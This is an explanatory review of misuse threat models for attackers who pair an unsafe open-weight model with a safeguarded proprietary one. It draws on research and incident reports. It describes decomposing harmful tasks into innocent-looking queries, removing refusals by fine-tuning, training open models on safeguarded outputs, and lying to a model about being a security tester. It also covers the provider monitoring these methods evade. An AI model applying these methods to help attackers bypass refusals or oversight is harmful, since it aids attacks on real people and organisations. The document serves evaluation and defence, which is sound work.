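# Misuse Threat Models for Attackers Who Combine Open-Weight and Safeguarded AI Models

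## Why testing one model at a time can miss misuse

Misuse is the deliberate use of an AI model to cause harm, such as breaking into a computer network or planning an attack on people. Companies usually test for it before they release a model. Testers ask the model for harmful help, either openly or by trickery, and count how often they get it. The result describes only that model, but a real attacker can use several and pass work between them. Researchers have therefore written threat models for an attacker who has both open-weight and safeguarded models. A threat model defines who the attacker is, what tools they have and what counts as success, precisely enough for an evaluator to test.

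The models discussed here are large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text and then produce text or computer code on request. A model stores what it has learned in its parameters, or weights, which are a very long list of numbers. Some developers publish the weights. Anyone can download one of these open-weight models, alter it and run it on a private machine, where nobody else sees the requests. Other developers keep the weights private and sell access over the internet. Every request then passes through the provider's computers, where the provider can filter it, log it and, if necessary, close the account.

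Most developers also put a model through safety training, an extra round of training that teaches it to refuse harmful requests. A model that refuses may still be able to answer, so developers keep helpful-only versions, which lack the refusal training, to measure that ability. Attackers have no access to those versions, but they can make something similar from an open-weight model. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) points out that modest further training removes such a model's refusals. An unsafe open model is an open-weight model that answers harmful requests, either because somebody removed its refusals or because its developer never trained them in. A safeguarded model is a proprietary model that its provider serves with safety training, filters and monitoring.

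Uplift is the attacker's success rate with the safeguarded model minus the success rate without it. Suppose, with invented figures, that an attacker completes 10 of 100 harmful tasks with only an unsafe open model, and 45 when a safeguarded model is also available. The baseline is 10 percent, and the absolute risk, with everything available, is 45 percent. The uplift of 35 percentage points is the marginal risk, which is the risk that one model adds to what is already available. Counting refusals does not measure any of these quantities.

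### Ability in one model, willingness in the other

Most harmful tasks include some harmless work. Much of the work in a cyberattack, for example, is ordinary programming, which is often the difficult part, and a small change at the end may be all that reveals the purpose. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) argues that an attacker can exploit this by splitting the task between two models. The attacker gives the hard but harmless part to a safeguarded model, which is capable and has no reason to refuse, and the easy but malicious part to an unsafe open model, which has little ability but does not refuse. Splitting a task this way is called decomposition.

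A standard misuse test gives each model the whole task. The open-weight model tries and fails, so the tester concludes that it is too weak to be dangerous. The safeguarded model refuses, so the tester concludes that its safety training works. Both conclusions are correct, but they don't cover what one person can do with both models. Jones and colleagues tested this combination with two older models, Claude 3 Opus (2024) and Llama 2 70B (2023). Together, the models wrote working code with a deliberately planted flaw in about 43 percent of cases, while neither model alone did so in more than about 3 percent.

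This scheme differs from a jailbreak, a prompt built to make a safety-trained model break its rules, because the attacker never has to get past the safeguarded model's refusals. Developers can hope to fix jailbreaks one by one. But when a model answers an innocent request, its training is not at fault, and more of the same training would only make it refuse innocent requests from everyone else too.

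### How the idea developed

An early version of this argument involved only one model. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) defines censorship as any method by which a provider restricts a model's inputs or outputs to a permitted set. Part of the paper's argument rests on Rice's theorem, a result in the theory of computation. If the output is a computer program, deciding whether it is permissible means deciding how the program will behave, and the theorem shows that no general procedure can settle any non-trivial question of that sort for all programs. The paper concedes that the theorem does not strictly apply to real systems, whose inputs and memory are finite, but notes that virus detection has run into much the same difficulty in practice.

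Glukhov and colleagues' other argument, which Jones and colleagues later extended, is that a user can ask for harmless pieces in separate conversations and put them together afterwards. They called such requests mosaic prompts, and gave the example of a malicious program whose component functions are each ordinary code. A better filter does not help, because each output is permissible on its own. The argument assumes that the user knows how the pieces fit together. Glukhov and colleagues concluded that providers should treat misuse as a computer security problem, with access controls and monitoring of users, and stop expecting a classifier to solve it.

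Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a broader claim in March 2024, in Normal Tech's *AI safety is not a model property*. Their main example is the phishing email, whose harm lies in the malicious page or attachment it directs the reader to. The model has no access to that page or attachment, so it could refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all. They allow exceptions for content that is wrong in any context, such as sexual images of children. They also asked evaluators to measure marginal risk, and observed that judging an account by hundreds of queries is far easier than judging each query alone. Later researchers called the automated form of this account-level judgment stateful monitoring.

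*AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply from May 2024, accepted several of these points but objected to the blanket conclusion, arguing that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system around it. The objection seems right, but it does not change the problem of the two-model attacker, which depends only on the narrower premise that a model cannot judge a whole task from a harmless fragment.

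Jones and colleagues extended the mosaic argument to a second model a few months later. In the original argument, every piece had to look harmless because one censored model had to supply them all. If the attacker also has an unsafe open model, some pieces can be openly malicious, provided they are easy enough for that model. The open model, though weaker, can also split up the task, so the user needs less knowledge. As a result, even a perfectly aligned model can contribute to harm without producing a malicious output. Safety tests also go out of date, since any new release, including a competitor's, creates new combinations. The conference version is Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2025), in the proceedings of the International Conference on Machine Learning.

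Such attacks are also hard to score, because jailbreak tests check only whether the model produced a forbidden output. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024) proposes measuring how much closer the attacker came to the forbidden answer over the whole exchange, by comparing the attacker's confidence in the right answer before and after. By this measure, an attacker who already knew the answer gains nothing, however many replies the model gives. The paper also proves that a defence that limits this kind of leakage must make the model less useful to honest users, because the same information serves both them and attackers.

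Brown and colleagues turned these ideas into a benchmark in 2025. They objected that existing tests were either so easy that a web search or an unsafe open model could solve them, or so mild that safeguarded models did not refuse them. They placed the example tasks of Jones and colleagues in the second group because newer models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet did not refuse them. A test can show uplift only if the weak model fails it, and can show whether safeguards work only if the safeguarded model refuses it. On fifty biology questions chosen to meet both conditions, GPT-5 (2025) answered about 1 percent correctly when asked directly, while an attacker using decomposition got about half right. Brown and colleagues explicitly assume that open-weight models are weaker than proprietary ones and that attackers can make open-weight models unsafe.

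### What real incidents show

On 1 January 2025 a US Army soldier blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump International hotel in Las Vegas. He died, by suicide according to the authorities, and seven people were injured. Police said he had used generative AI "including ChatGPT", according to the Associated Press' *Man who exploded Tesla Cybertruck outside Trump hotel used ChatGPT to plan* (2025). Brown and colleagues open their paper with this case as an example of a harmful project spread over questions that each look benign on their own.

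The Las Vegas Cybertruck explosion is a less clear-cut example than it is made out to be. According to ABC News' *Las Vegas Cybertruck explosion suspect used ChatGPT to plan attack* (2025), the suspect asked about explosives outright, so a monitor that read single requests might have noticed. The sheriff cited "clear evidence" that ChatGPT helped with the planning, but measuring uplift would require knowing how far the suspect could have got without it. Experts interviewed for the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Was AI a catalyst in the Cybertruck explosion?* (2025) disagreed about how worrying the chatbot's role was.

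Brown and colleagues cite a second case, from an OpenAI threat report of February 2025, in which people applied for remote jobs under false identities and used language models at each step of recruitment. A request for help with a cover letter looks innocent, and the fraud becomes visible only when someone looks at many requests together. They do not name a second model in their account of the case.

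Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-documented case of splitting. In mid-September 2025, the company detected an operation that it attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The operators targeted roughly 30 organisations and broke into a handful. Anthropic estimates that its model, Claude, carried out 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. Claude worked within a framework that broke each attack into small technical tasks, each of which "appeared legitimate when evaluated in isolation".

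Because innocent-looking tasks alone were not enough, the operators also told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. Claude itself split up the work and handed the tasks to other copies of Claude. Jones and colleagues describe attackers using an unsafe open model for work that a safeguarded model would refuse, whereas these operators lied to the safeguarded model to make it comply. They were eventually detected through their sustained pattern of activity, the kind of evidence that stateful monitoring collects.

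These incidents provide much weaker evidence for the pairing of two models. Neither the Las Vegas attack nor the espionage campaign, as described, shows anyone combining a safeguarded model with an unsafe open one. But a provider's report is unlikely to reveal such a combination. Anthropic notes that it can see only the use of Claude. Investigators would learn more from a seized computer than from a provider's logs, because an open-weight model on the attacker's own machine leaves no record with any company, and the provider of the safeguarded model would see a customer asking ordinary questions.

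Later reports share this limit. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in seven areas of harm. Anthropic chose the cases because they were notable and novel, and says in a statement carried by WDBO that they "aren't typical misuse". Cases chosen that way can show that a method exists, but not how common it is. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) reports that the company also accuses Chinese labs, including Moonshot and DeepSeek, of copying its models. That accusation is about how a lab built its product, and is not evidence that an attacker divided a harmful task between two models.

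Anthropic analysed a broader sample of cyber misuse, covering 832 accounts it had banned between March 2025 and March 2026, and found that orchestration now separates high-risk actors from low-risk ones more than technical skill does. This is consistent with an attacker whose main contribution is to divide work and reassemble it. However, the sample includes only people whom Anthropic caught, and an attacker who sent Claude only the innocent parts of a task would be among the least likely to be caught.

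## Describing the attacker, the two models and success

To simulate a two-model attacker, an evaluator has to decide what the attacker may do and when the attempt ends. Jones and colleagues define both in a few lines of notation. Most later choices, such as the attacker's budget or the version of the proprietary model, specify one of the terms in that notation.

### The formal threat model

The attacker holds a set of models, M. Each model m in M turns a prompt x into an output o = m(x). A yes-or-no test r gives r(o) = 1 if the output is the harmful product the attacker wants, and 0 otherwise. The attacker also keeps a transcript, τ, of the model, prompt and output in every earlier query:

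τ = {(m₁, x₁, o₁), …, (mₙ₋₁, xₙ₋₁, oₙ₋₁)}

A strategy is a rule, a, that takes the models, the transcript and the test as inputs and picks the next prompt and model:

a(M, τ, r) = (xₙ, mₙ)

The attacker wins as soon as r(oₙ) = 1 and fails after N rounds without a win. A two-model attacker has M = {W, S}, where W is the unsafe open model and S is the safeguarded model. If M contains only one model, or several copies of the same one, the definition reduces to an ordinary single-model test. In one strategy that Jones and colleagues tried, W proposes three harmless tasks related to the harmful one, S solves them, and W attempts the harmful task with the three solutions in context. This takes five queries, so N must be at least five.

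Because r is an input to the rule, the notation assumes that the attacker always knows what would count as success and can check each output without using time or resources. This is realistic for a computer program, which the attacker can run, but much less so for a laboratory procedure, where finding a mistake may take weeks. The test also applies to one output at a time, so if the harm lies in a collection of outputs, the last query has to assemble them. The notation also leaves out the provider, so the attacker can run out of rounds but cannot lose the account. Brown and colleagues filled this gap by adding a defender, who can follow a user's queries across sessions and block the user.

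Researchers have usually set N for convenience. Brown and colleagues allowed twelve calls to the strong model per question in every attack they tested. Glukhov and colleagues also capped the number of queries, and their attacks typically used six. These limits allow fair comparisons between attacks, but they are not estimates of how long a real attacker would persist.

### Why the attacker must be bounded

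Jones and colleagues require a bounded attacker, one whose own contribution is limited. Otherwise, an attacker who can already write the harmful program could paste it into any model, ask for a copy and pass the test. Their success rate would be 100 percent with or without S, so the uplift would be zero.

They describe two situations in which such a limit arises naturally. In the first, the attacker wants to automate the misuse, so a person must choose the strategy in advance and cannot step in to repair each output. In the second, the models are superhuman and no person could produce the output alone. Their experiments mostly concern automation.

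Automation also better describes what a skilled attacker gains from a model. The state-sponsored operators in the 2025 espionage campaign presumably already knew how to break into a network. Claude let them work on about thirty targets with little human labour. Because such a group could complete one intrusion with or without the model, an evaluator has to measure speed, cost or the number of targets rather than whether a single intrusion succeeds.

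Brown and colleagues assume that the attacker does not know the answer to the harmful question. They enforce this by having a weak model, Qwen2.5-7B (2024), both split the question and assemble the final answer, while the strong model only answers the questions in between. If a more knowledgeable model did the splitting, it might put part of the answer into its questions, and the evaluator would then credit the strong model with knowledge the attacker already had. When Brown and colleagues later trained the splitting model to split questions better, they checked for this by running the attack without a strong model. Accuracy stayed at roughly 30 percent with or without the training, not far above the 25 percent expected from guessing among four options.

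### Who the attacker is and what they have

AI developers often describe attackers loosely. Zhang's master's project at Tsinghua University, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), collects the descriptions in twelve developers' safety policies, covering cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Magic's policy describes a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing. Google DeepMind's refers to "low to medium resourced actors", and the policies of Cohere, Naver and Nvidia describe no attacker in these areas. Zhang also notes that large open-weight developers such as DeepSeek have mostly published no such descriptions, although they cannot recall a model after release.

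Zhang proposes six attributes, each with four or five tiers, for a total of 29. The last column below applies them to an attacker with two models, which Zhang does not do.

| Attribute | Lowest tier | Highest tier | What it decides for a two-model attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication | Writes prompts in existing interfaces | Extends what the field thinks possible | Whether the attacker can run W privately or retrain it |
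| Prior domain knowledge | None that is relevant | Intuitive mastery | The baseline, and whether the attacker can recognise a good answer |
| Organisational capacity | One person or a small cluster | An institution of 100 or more people | How many tasks and accounts can run in parallel |
| Operational infrastructure | Consumer devices and public resources | Large, permanent facilities | Which open models the attacker's machines can run |
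| Financial capacity | Under $1,000 | Over $10 million | How many queries and how much hardware the attacker can buy |
| Time horizon | Under 24 hours | Six months or more | The size of N, and whether there is time to train W first |

The main advantage of this scheme is that the attributes vary separately. Zhang compares a lone graduate microbiologist with a criminal group of five who want money quickly. The microbiologist already has the knowledge and mainly needs help with planning, while the group has technical skill but lacks knowledge of its target. Developers would therefore learn little about one from an evaluation of the other, even though both might be called "moderately capable". Zhang wants developers to fill in the profile before running the test, much as medical researchers register a trial in advance. This would particularly help in measuring uplift, because two laboratories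 that assume different attackers subtract different baselines.

The tiers also help set the attacker's budget. Zhang says that the number of attempts an evaluator should allow, N, depends on the attacker's time and money, and gives 5 and 100 as examples. Hardware is harder to assign to a tier because attackers can rent or buy it. One Nvidia H100, a processor used for training and running models, costs about $40,000 according to Zhang, so buying eight would put an attacker well into the $50,000 to $1 million tier. But Brown and colleagues trained their small splitting model on eight H100s in 40 minutes, and renting them for that long would cost far less. A threat model should therefore state whether the attacker rents or buys hardware.

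The evidence behind the tiers is uneven. The money tiers rest largely on a study of forty jihadist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all of which cost less than $50,000. For the time tiers, Zhang combines how long terrorists planned their attacks with how long intruders stayed inside a network before detection, and concedes that these are different phases of an operation.

No attribute covers which models the attacker holds or what access they have to a proprietary one, which is the larger omission for the two-model problem. There is also no row for motive, and fraud is outside the scope. The tier boundaries can also be hard to apply. Zhang places the microbiologist in the tier for people who run their own models, yet describes someone with little experience beyond consumer interfaces. The criminal group is in the tier for actors who control their own infrastructure, yet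 it rents its infrastructure. The microbiologist's case matters more here because someone who can use only consumer interfaces cannot run W privately.

Evaluators often classify attackers as novices, skilled criminals or states. A novice has the lowest baseline and so the most room for uplift, but may be unable to run an open model or to tell a good answer from a bad one. A state agency can do both, but it has its own specialists, so the safeguarded model may add little except speed. The greatest uplift may go to a skilled criminal working in an unfamiliar field, who can operate both models but lacks the knowledge that the safeguarded model supplies. This is a conjecture until someone tests all three kinds of attacker on the same tasks. If the test uses a weak model in place of a novice, the evaluator also has to show that the model resembles a novice.

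### Which two models

A sensible attacker would choose the most capable open model that answers harmful requests and runs on the available hardware. The evaluator should choose the same one, because a weaker model lowers the baseline and inflates the measured uplift. This choice can change the baseline greatly. On the biology questions of Brown and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B does no better than guessing, while the larger Qwen2.5-72B, also an open model, gets 68 percent right on its own. The largest model is not always the best choice. In the 2024 experiments of Jones and colleagues, Mistral 7B alone wrote working code with the requested flaw in 24 percent of cases, against 2 percent for the much larger Llama 2 70B.

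The attacker must also be able to obtain an unsafe version. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove an open model's safeguards, but that highly motivated attackers remain a concern. Zhang's scheme classes altering a model's weights as an expert skill, two tiers above running a model on one's own machine. But if one expert publishes an altered model, everyone else needs only the skill to run it.

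The evaluator should describe S just as precisely, since a provider may offer some versions of a model to any customer and others only to people whose identity it has checked. Zhang gives the example of Anthropic's Mythos, which the company held back from public release because of its cyber abilities. An ordinary criminal's set M should not contain such a model unless the evaluator also explains how the criminal got access. M also should not contain a helpful-only version of S, which Brown and colleagues use only to build the test and confirm that the questions have answers.

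Filters can change the result even when the questions are harmless. In *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs*, Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) put ordinary chemistry questions to a demonstration system with added classifiers, and the system refused 99.92 percent of them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024), without those classifiers, had answered questions of the same kind. The researchers had to collect different harmless questions before they could continue. The threat model should give the version, the date and the filters in place, because a result reported only for "Claude" would not show this difference.

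### What counts as success

The yes-or-no test r should pass only results the attacker could use. Jones and colleagues counted flawed code as a success only if it also performed its normal function, because nobody would install a program that didn't work. Such a test suits tasks with a finished product, but it doesn't measure partial progress.

Glukhov and colleagues distinguish two kinds of attacker by what they want. A security adversary tries to force a forbidden output from the model, and either gets it or does not. An inferential adversary wants to know something and may learn it gradually from permissible answers. For an inferential adversary, their before-and-after comparison takes this form, where p is the probability the attacker gives to the right answer:

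leakage = p(after) × log [p(after) / p(before)]

A rise from 0.1 to 0.9 and a rise from 0.001 to 0.009 are both ninefold. Multiplying by the final probability makes the first rise count a hundred times as much. This is reasonable because an attacker at 0.009 still has almost no idea of the answer. But the formula works only with a question that has one correct answer and an attacker whose probabilities the evaluator can read, which in practice means a language model taking a multiple-choice test.

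Longer answers need a grader, and the grader can be wrong. Kaunismaa and colleagues planted realistic mistakes in chemical procedures, where one wrong detail can make the whole answer useless. Grading with a checklist of technical keywords lowered the score for only 10.5 percent of the mistakes, while comparing each stage with reference answers lowered it for 50.9 percent. Even with the better method, an evaluator could easily record a success that would fail in a real laboratory.

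### Two ways to join the models

In decomposition, the attacker uses S during the harmful task, whereas in an elicitation attack, the attacker uses S beforehand to produce training material. Kaunismaa and colleagues collected a safeguarded model's answers to thousands of harmless questions in a field close to the harmful one, then trained an open model on them. The decomposition attacker works with M = {W, S}. The elicitation attacker turns W into an improved model, W′, before the first round and then works with M = {W′} alone. Uplift is the success rate of W′ minus that of W.

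The second route takes more work at the start. Kaunismaa and colleagues used about 4,000 to 10,000 training examples, compared with the six or twelve queries per task in the decomposition experiments. The attacker also needs the skill to retrain a model, which puts them in Zhang's expert tier. They have to know in advance which field will matter, because training on more distant subjects helped much less. Once the model is trained, the attacker no longer needs S and can attempt any number of tasks in that field on a private machine, with no further risk of a refusal or a ban. With 2024 models, the training closed about 39 percent of the gap between Llama 3.3 70B and a jailbroken Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

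The timing matters even more to the provider. An attacker who relies on decomposition has to send new requests for every task while the harmful work is under way. If the provider connects those requests, closing the account may stop the attack. In an elicitation attack, all the requests arrive before the harmful work begins, and none of them need concern a particular victim or plan. The provider might notice the volume of requests, or might require proof of identity before answering advanced questions in the relevant field, a measure Kaunismaa and colleagues suggest. Closing the account after the training has finished does not remove what the open model has learned.

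The routes can also overlap. Brown and colleagues (2025) trained their splitting model on 700 harmless examples from o3-mini, a safeguarded model, and used it in a decomposition attack on other safeguarded models. An evaluator who rules out training should therefore rule it out for every part of the attack, including the splitting.

### A worked example: fraud

The task below simplifies the employment fraud that Brown and colleagues discuss. The attackers try to get a fake applicant shortlisted for a remote job at a fictional company, with assessors playing the employer. The attackers are modelled on the criminal group Zhang describes, but have less money and technical skill and more time.

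| Item | Choice |
|---|---|
| Attacker | Five people under informal leadership, who want money |
| Knowledge and skill | They understand recruitment in outline; they can run an open model but not retrain one |
| Resources | $1,000 to $50,000, one month, consumer computers and rented processors |
| Bound | They cannot write convincing applications unaided; the evaluator fixes the strategy in advance and nobody edits the outputs |
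| Open model, W | The strongest model that answers the requests and fits the budget, with its name and date |
| Safeguarded model, S | The version on public sale, with its date and all its filters; no helpful-only or restricted version |
| Route | Decomposition during the task; no training beforehand |
| Limit | Twelve calls to S per application; any number of calls to W within the month |
| Success, r = 1 | Assessors who do not know how the application was made put it on the shortlist |
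| Baseline | The same group, money and month, with W and web search but without S |
| Provider | Sees every request to S under one account and may refuse or close the account; a closed account ends the attempt |
| Left out | Jailbreaks, additional accounts, and everything after the shortlist |

Changing one row often means changing others. If the group could retrain a model, an elicitation attack would become possible, and the limit of twelve calls would no longer describe its use of S. A member who had worked in recruitment would raise the baseline and probably lower the uplift. If the group used several accounts, the provider would have to link them before it could see the whole pattern.

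The success row also omits whether the fraud is profitable, which neither the yes-or-no test nor Zhang's tiers take into account. A shortlisted application earns nothing, and people who commit fraud for money will stop if it costs more than it brings in. An evaluator could record the cost of each success with and without S, which would also reveal a group that succeeds no more often with S but spends far less per success.

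## Testing whether the proprietary model is stronger and the open one can be made unsafe

An attacker gains from combining two models only if each has something the other lacks. Brown and colleagues start from the premises that proprietary models are stronger than open-weight ones and that attackers can make open-weight models answer harmful requests. If the proprietary model is not stronger at a given task, the attacker can usually do without it. If the open-weight model cannot be made to answer harmful requests, the attacker has no model for the openly malicious part. Brown and colleagues supported the first premise with a 2024 estimate that open models trailed by at least six months, and added that the gap was closing. That estimate is now old, so an evaluator has to check both premises for the models and task at hand.

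### How far open models trail

Three organisations measured the lag in 2026. Epoch AI, a research group, combines results from many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Its running list of findings, *Open-weight models*, includes the newest figure, from October 2026. Two government bodies ran their own tests and published reports in July 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*. Z.ai, a Chinese company, makes the GLM models, and its competitor DeepSeek makes V4-Pro.

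| Measured by | Open model | Tasks | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | The best one available each day, January to May 2026 | Many benchmarks combined | 4 months on average, or 6 under a stricter rule |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Science, mathematics, software and cyber | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cyber only | About 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 70 short cyber tasks | 4 months |
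| AISI, July 2026 | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 70 short cyber tasks | 5 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | A simulated attack on a company network | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber benchmarks combined | 6 to 7 months |

Epoch AI calculated its May figure by taking the best open model on each day and finding the latest date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. It re-estimated the scores many times from resampled benchmark results and applied a lenient standard, under which an open model had caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5 percent of the resamples. Noisier scores therefore produce a shorter lag, because they make it harder to tell two models apart. The lag rises to six months if the open model's best estimate has to exceed the closed model's. Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, scored 151.6, above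 GPT-5 from August 2025 (150.0) but below Gemini 3 Pro from November 2025 (153.5), so on best estimates it was at least five months behind.

Epoch AI gives two reasons why its figure may be too low. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, perhaps because their developers tune them to the public ones. Leading companies also keep some of their strongest models unreleased. The second reason matters less for a threat model, since an ordinary attacker can't use an unreleased model.

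AISI's 70 short tasks range from some suited to a technical person with little security experience to others that need an expert with more than ten years of it. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well at every difficulty level as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out four months earlier.

The simulated network attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, a closed model released seven months earlier that was not at the frontier even then. The lag therefore looks longer for sustained attacks than for single skills. AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks, and the networks had no active defenders. It also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so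 it probably underestimates them slightly. AISI put the lag at 6 to 10 months for most of 2025.

The lag may have grown again. In April 2026, AISI saw some of the largest jumps in cyber ability since it began testing, in the closed models Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. AISI warned that its July result could not be used to predict whether open models would match them. The October figure does not show that the lag has grown, because Epoch AI used different tests and a newer open model.

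### The lag that a particular attacker faces

An average over many benchmarks can be badly wrong for the attacker's task. On three sets of competition mathematics problems, CAISI found GLM-5.2 level with the best closed models, with 95 percent or more correct. On ExploitBench, which scores how far a model gets in turning a known software flaw into a working attack, GLM-5.2 earned 21 percent of the available points, against 38 percent for Opus 4.8 and 41 percent for GPT-5.5. But Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that two security firms, Graphistry and Semgrep, found GLM-5.2 on par with leading US models at investigating incidents and finding vulnerabilities. So even within cybersecurity, whether the proprietary model is stronger depends on the task. An evaluator interested in fraud or biology can't rely on any of these figures.

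The test should also be one that developers have not seen. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on CAISI's unpublished software test. The LessWrong forum post *How far behind are open models* estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap between open and proprietary models by almost a factor of two.

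The same post warns that the gap can also look larger than it is, because outside companies that host open models may run them badly. To rule out such faults, CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers and first reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores. It also found that mathematics scores were 5 to 10 percent lower without a prompt that Z.ai supplies. In an uplift test, any such fault lowers the baseline and overstates the safeguarded model's contribution.

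The gap between open and proprietary models depends as much on which versions are compared as on the task. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.2 trailed Mythos Preview by 36 points but GPT-5.5 by 19. Most attackers cannot get access to Mythos, so the smaller gap applies to them. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using the models most capable of cyberattacks.

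Even the 19 points may be more than an attacker could obtain. CAISI switched off the closed models' system-level safeguards to measure their full capability, but the public versions have them on. These safeguards can make a large difference. SaferAI, a non-profit organisation, could not finish its cyber benchmark on Claude Opus 4.7 because the model refused too consistently, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, which takes the finding from TechCrunch.

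An evaluator needs scores with safeguards both off and on, as upper and lower limits on what an attacker can get from the model. The score with safeguards off overstates this because the deployed model will refuse some of the work. An attacker who uses decomposition never submits the whole harmful task, so the score for that task with safeguards on is too low.

The lag also depends on the attacker's hardware and budget. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on data-centre processors, which few attackers own. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models that fit on a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year or less. That could mean a much longer lag for an attacker who can't rent better hardware.

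Open models, however, are cheaper to run. One full run of AISI's network attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make about seventy runs with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus. Open models may therefore lag by less when compared at equal cost rather than at equal numbers of attempts, if more attempts help and failed ones do not alert the victim.

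Finally, an open model can trail the proprietary one and still be good enough for an attack. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox security fixes, which were public but had not yet reached users, into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. An attacker who wants only this has little need for a second model, however large the gap. Uren, in *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, goes further and argues that ordinary hacking no longer requires frontier models. His example is a low-skilled hacker who broke into at least 14 companies with Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. Uren believes the man could now do the same with Qwen 3.6, a model that runs on a private machine, but nobody has tested this. Evaluators should therefore report the open model's own success rate as well as the gap between it and the proprietary model.

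### Whether open models comply

Refusal training is one of the few safeguards that remain after a developer publishes a model's weights, but AISI says that anyone who has the weights can often reverse it easily. Brown and colleagues consider this strictly harder to defend against than jailbreaks. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) points out that altered versions of many open models are already available to download.

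GLM-5.2 had few safeguards to remove. SaferAI reported that it refused none of the offensive cyber tasks or dual-use biology tasks (those with both peaceful and harmful applications). CAISI found somewhat more resistance: GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 cyber requests that stated a malicious purpose, but none of ten longer tasks that involved building an attack on a software flaw. These results are compatible if refusals depend more on the stated purpose than on the task itself. On sensitive biology questions, GLM-5.2 complied more often than the US models CAISI tested and less often than other Chinese models. AISI said that safeguards barely impeded its tests of recent open models. The premise that the open model can be made unsafe therefore held for technical cyber work before anyone altered GLM-5.2.

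CAISI did not test altered versions, and it describes its results as a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the model. Leaving the refusals in place can also distort the baseline. When Brown and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-405B their biology questions directly, it got only 34 percent right, half the score of the much smaller Qwen2.5-72B. Brown and colleagues attribute the low score to refusals. A full test of the second premise has to show that an altered model complies and that it is as capable as before.

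### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI ran such a test before the company released its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025. They tried to make the larger version, gpt-oss-120b, as dangerous as they could in biology and cybersecurity. They assumed an attacker with expert staff, specialised data and a computing budget of at least $1 million, who could retrain the model extensively but could not build one like it from scratch. Few criminals have such resources, but the study was meant to find an upper limit.

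The researchers first trained the model to stop refusing. Its refusal rate on unsafe requests fell to nearly zero, and it kept its score on a difficult science benchmark. This result is the clearest evidence that the open model can be made unsafe. They then trained it further in biology, using web search and specialist data, and in cybersecurity, using hacking exercises.

For comparison they used OpenAI's o3, a proprietary model from April 2025. In biology they used a helpful-only version of it to approximate the most an attacker could get from o3 through jailbreaks or decomposition. The study therefore comes close to testing the first premise directly, since it compares the strongest W that a well-funded attacker could make with the most that S could contribute. In cybersecurity they used the ordinary o3, which refused only 0.7 percent of the time.

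The biology results were close. On OpenAI's four tests, the retrained gpt-oss scored one point above o3 on tacit knowledge (practical know-how that people rarely write down) and below it on the other three. It remained worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. On four more tests, run with the non-profit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average. The first premise, that the proprietary model is stronger, held on OpenAI's own tests but nearly failed on those run with SecureBio.

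Removing the refusals mattered most on a test with openly harmful questions. The released model scored about zero because it always refused, while the retrained model scored above the expert baseline of roughly 20 percent.

Retraining gpt-oss did little to improve its cybersecurity skills. Wallace and colleagues used 264 hacking exercises for training and kept the hardest set for the final test. Scores on that set rose slightly, within the margin of error, and every version of gpt-oss stayed below o3. On five simulated networks, all the models failed completely unless they received hints. The other techniques they tried added no more than four percentage points. They estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per exercise to solve 75 percent of the hardest set. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching published code for flaws, but so many failures on a live network would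 probably attract attention. Most of the model's mistakes were general ones, such as poor use of time and tools, and OpenAI had already trained it extensively in those skills before release.

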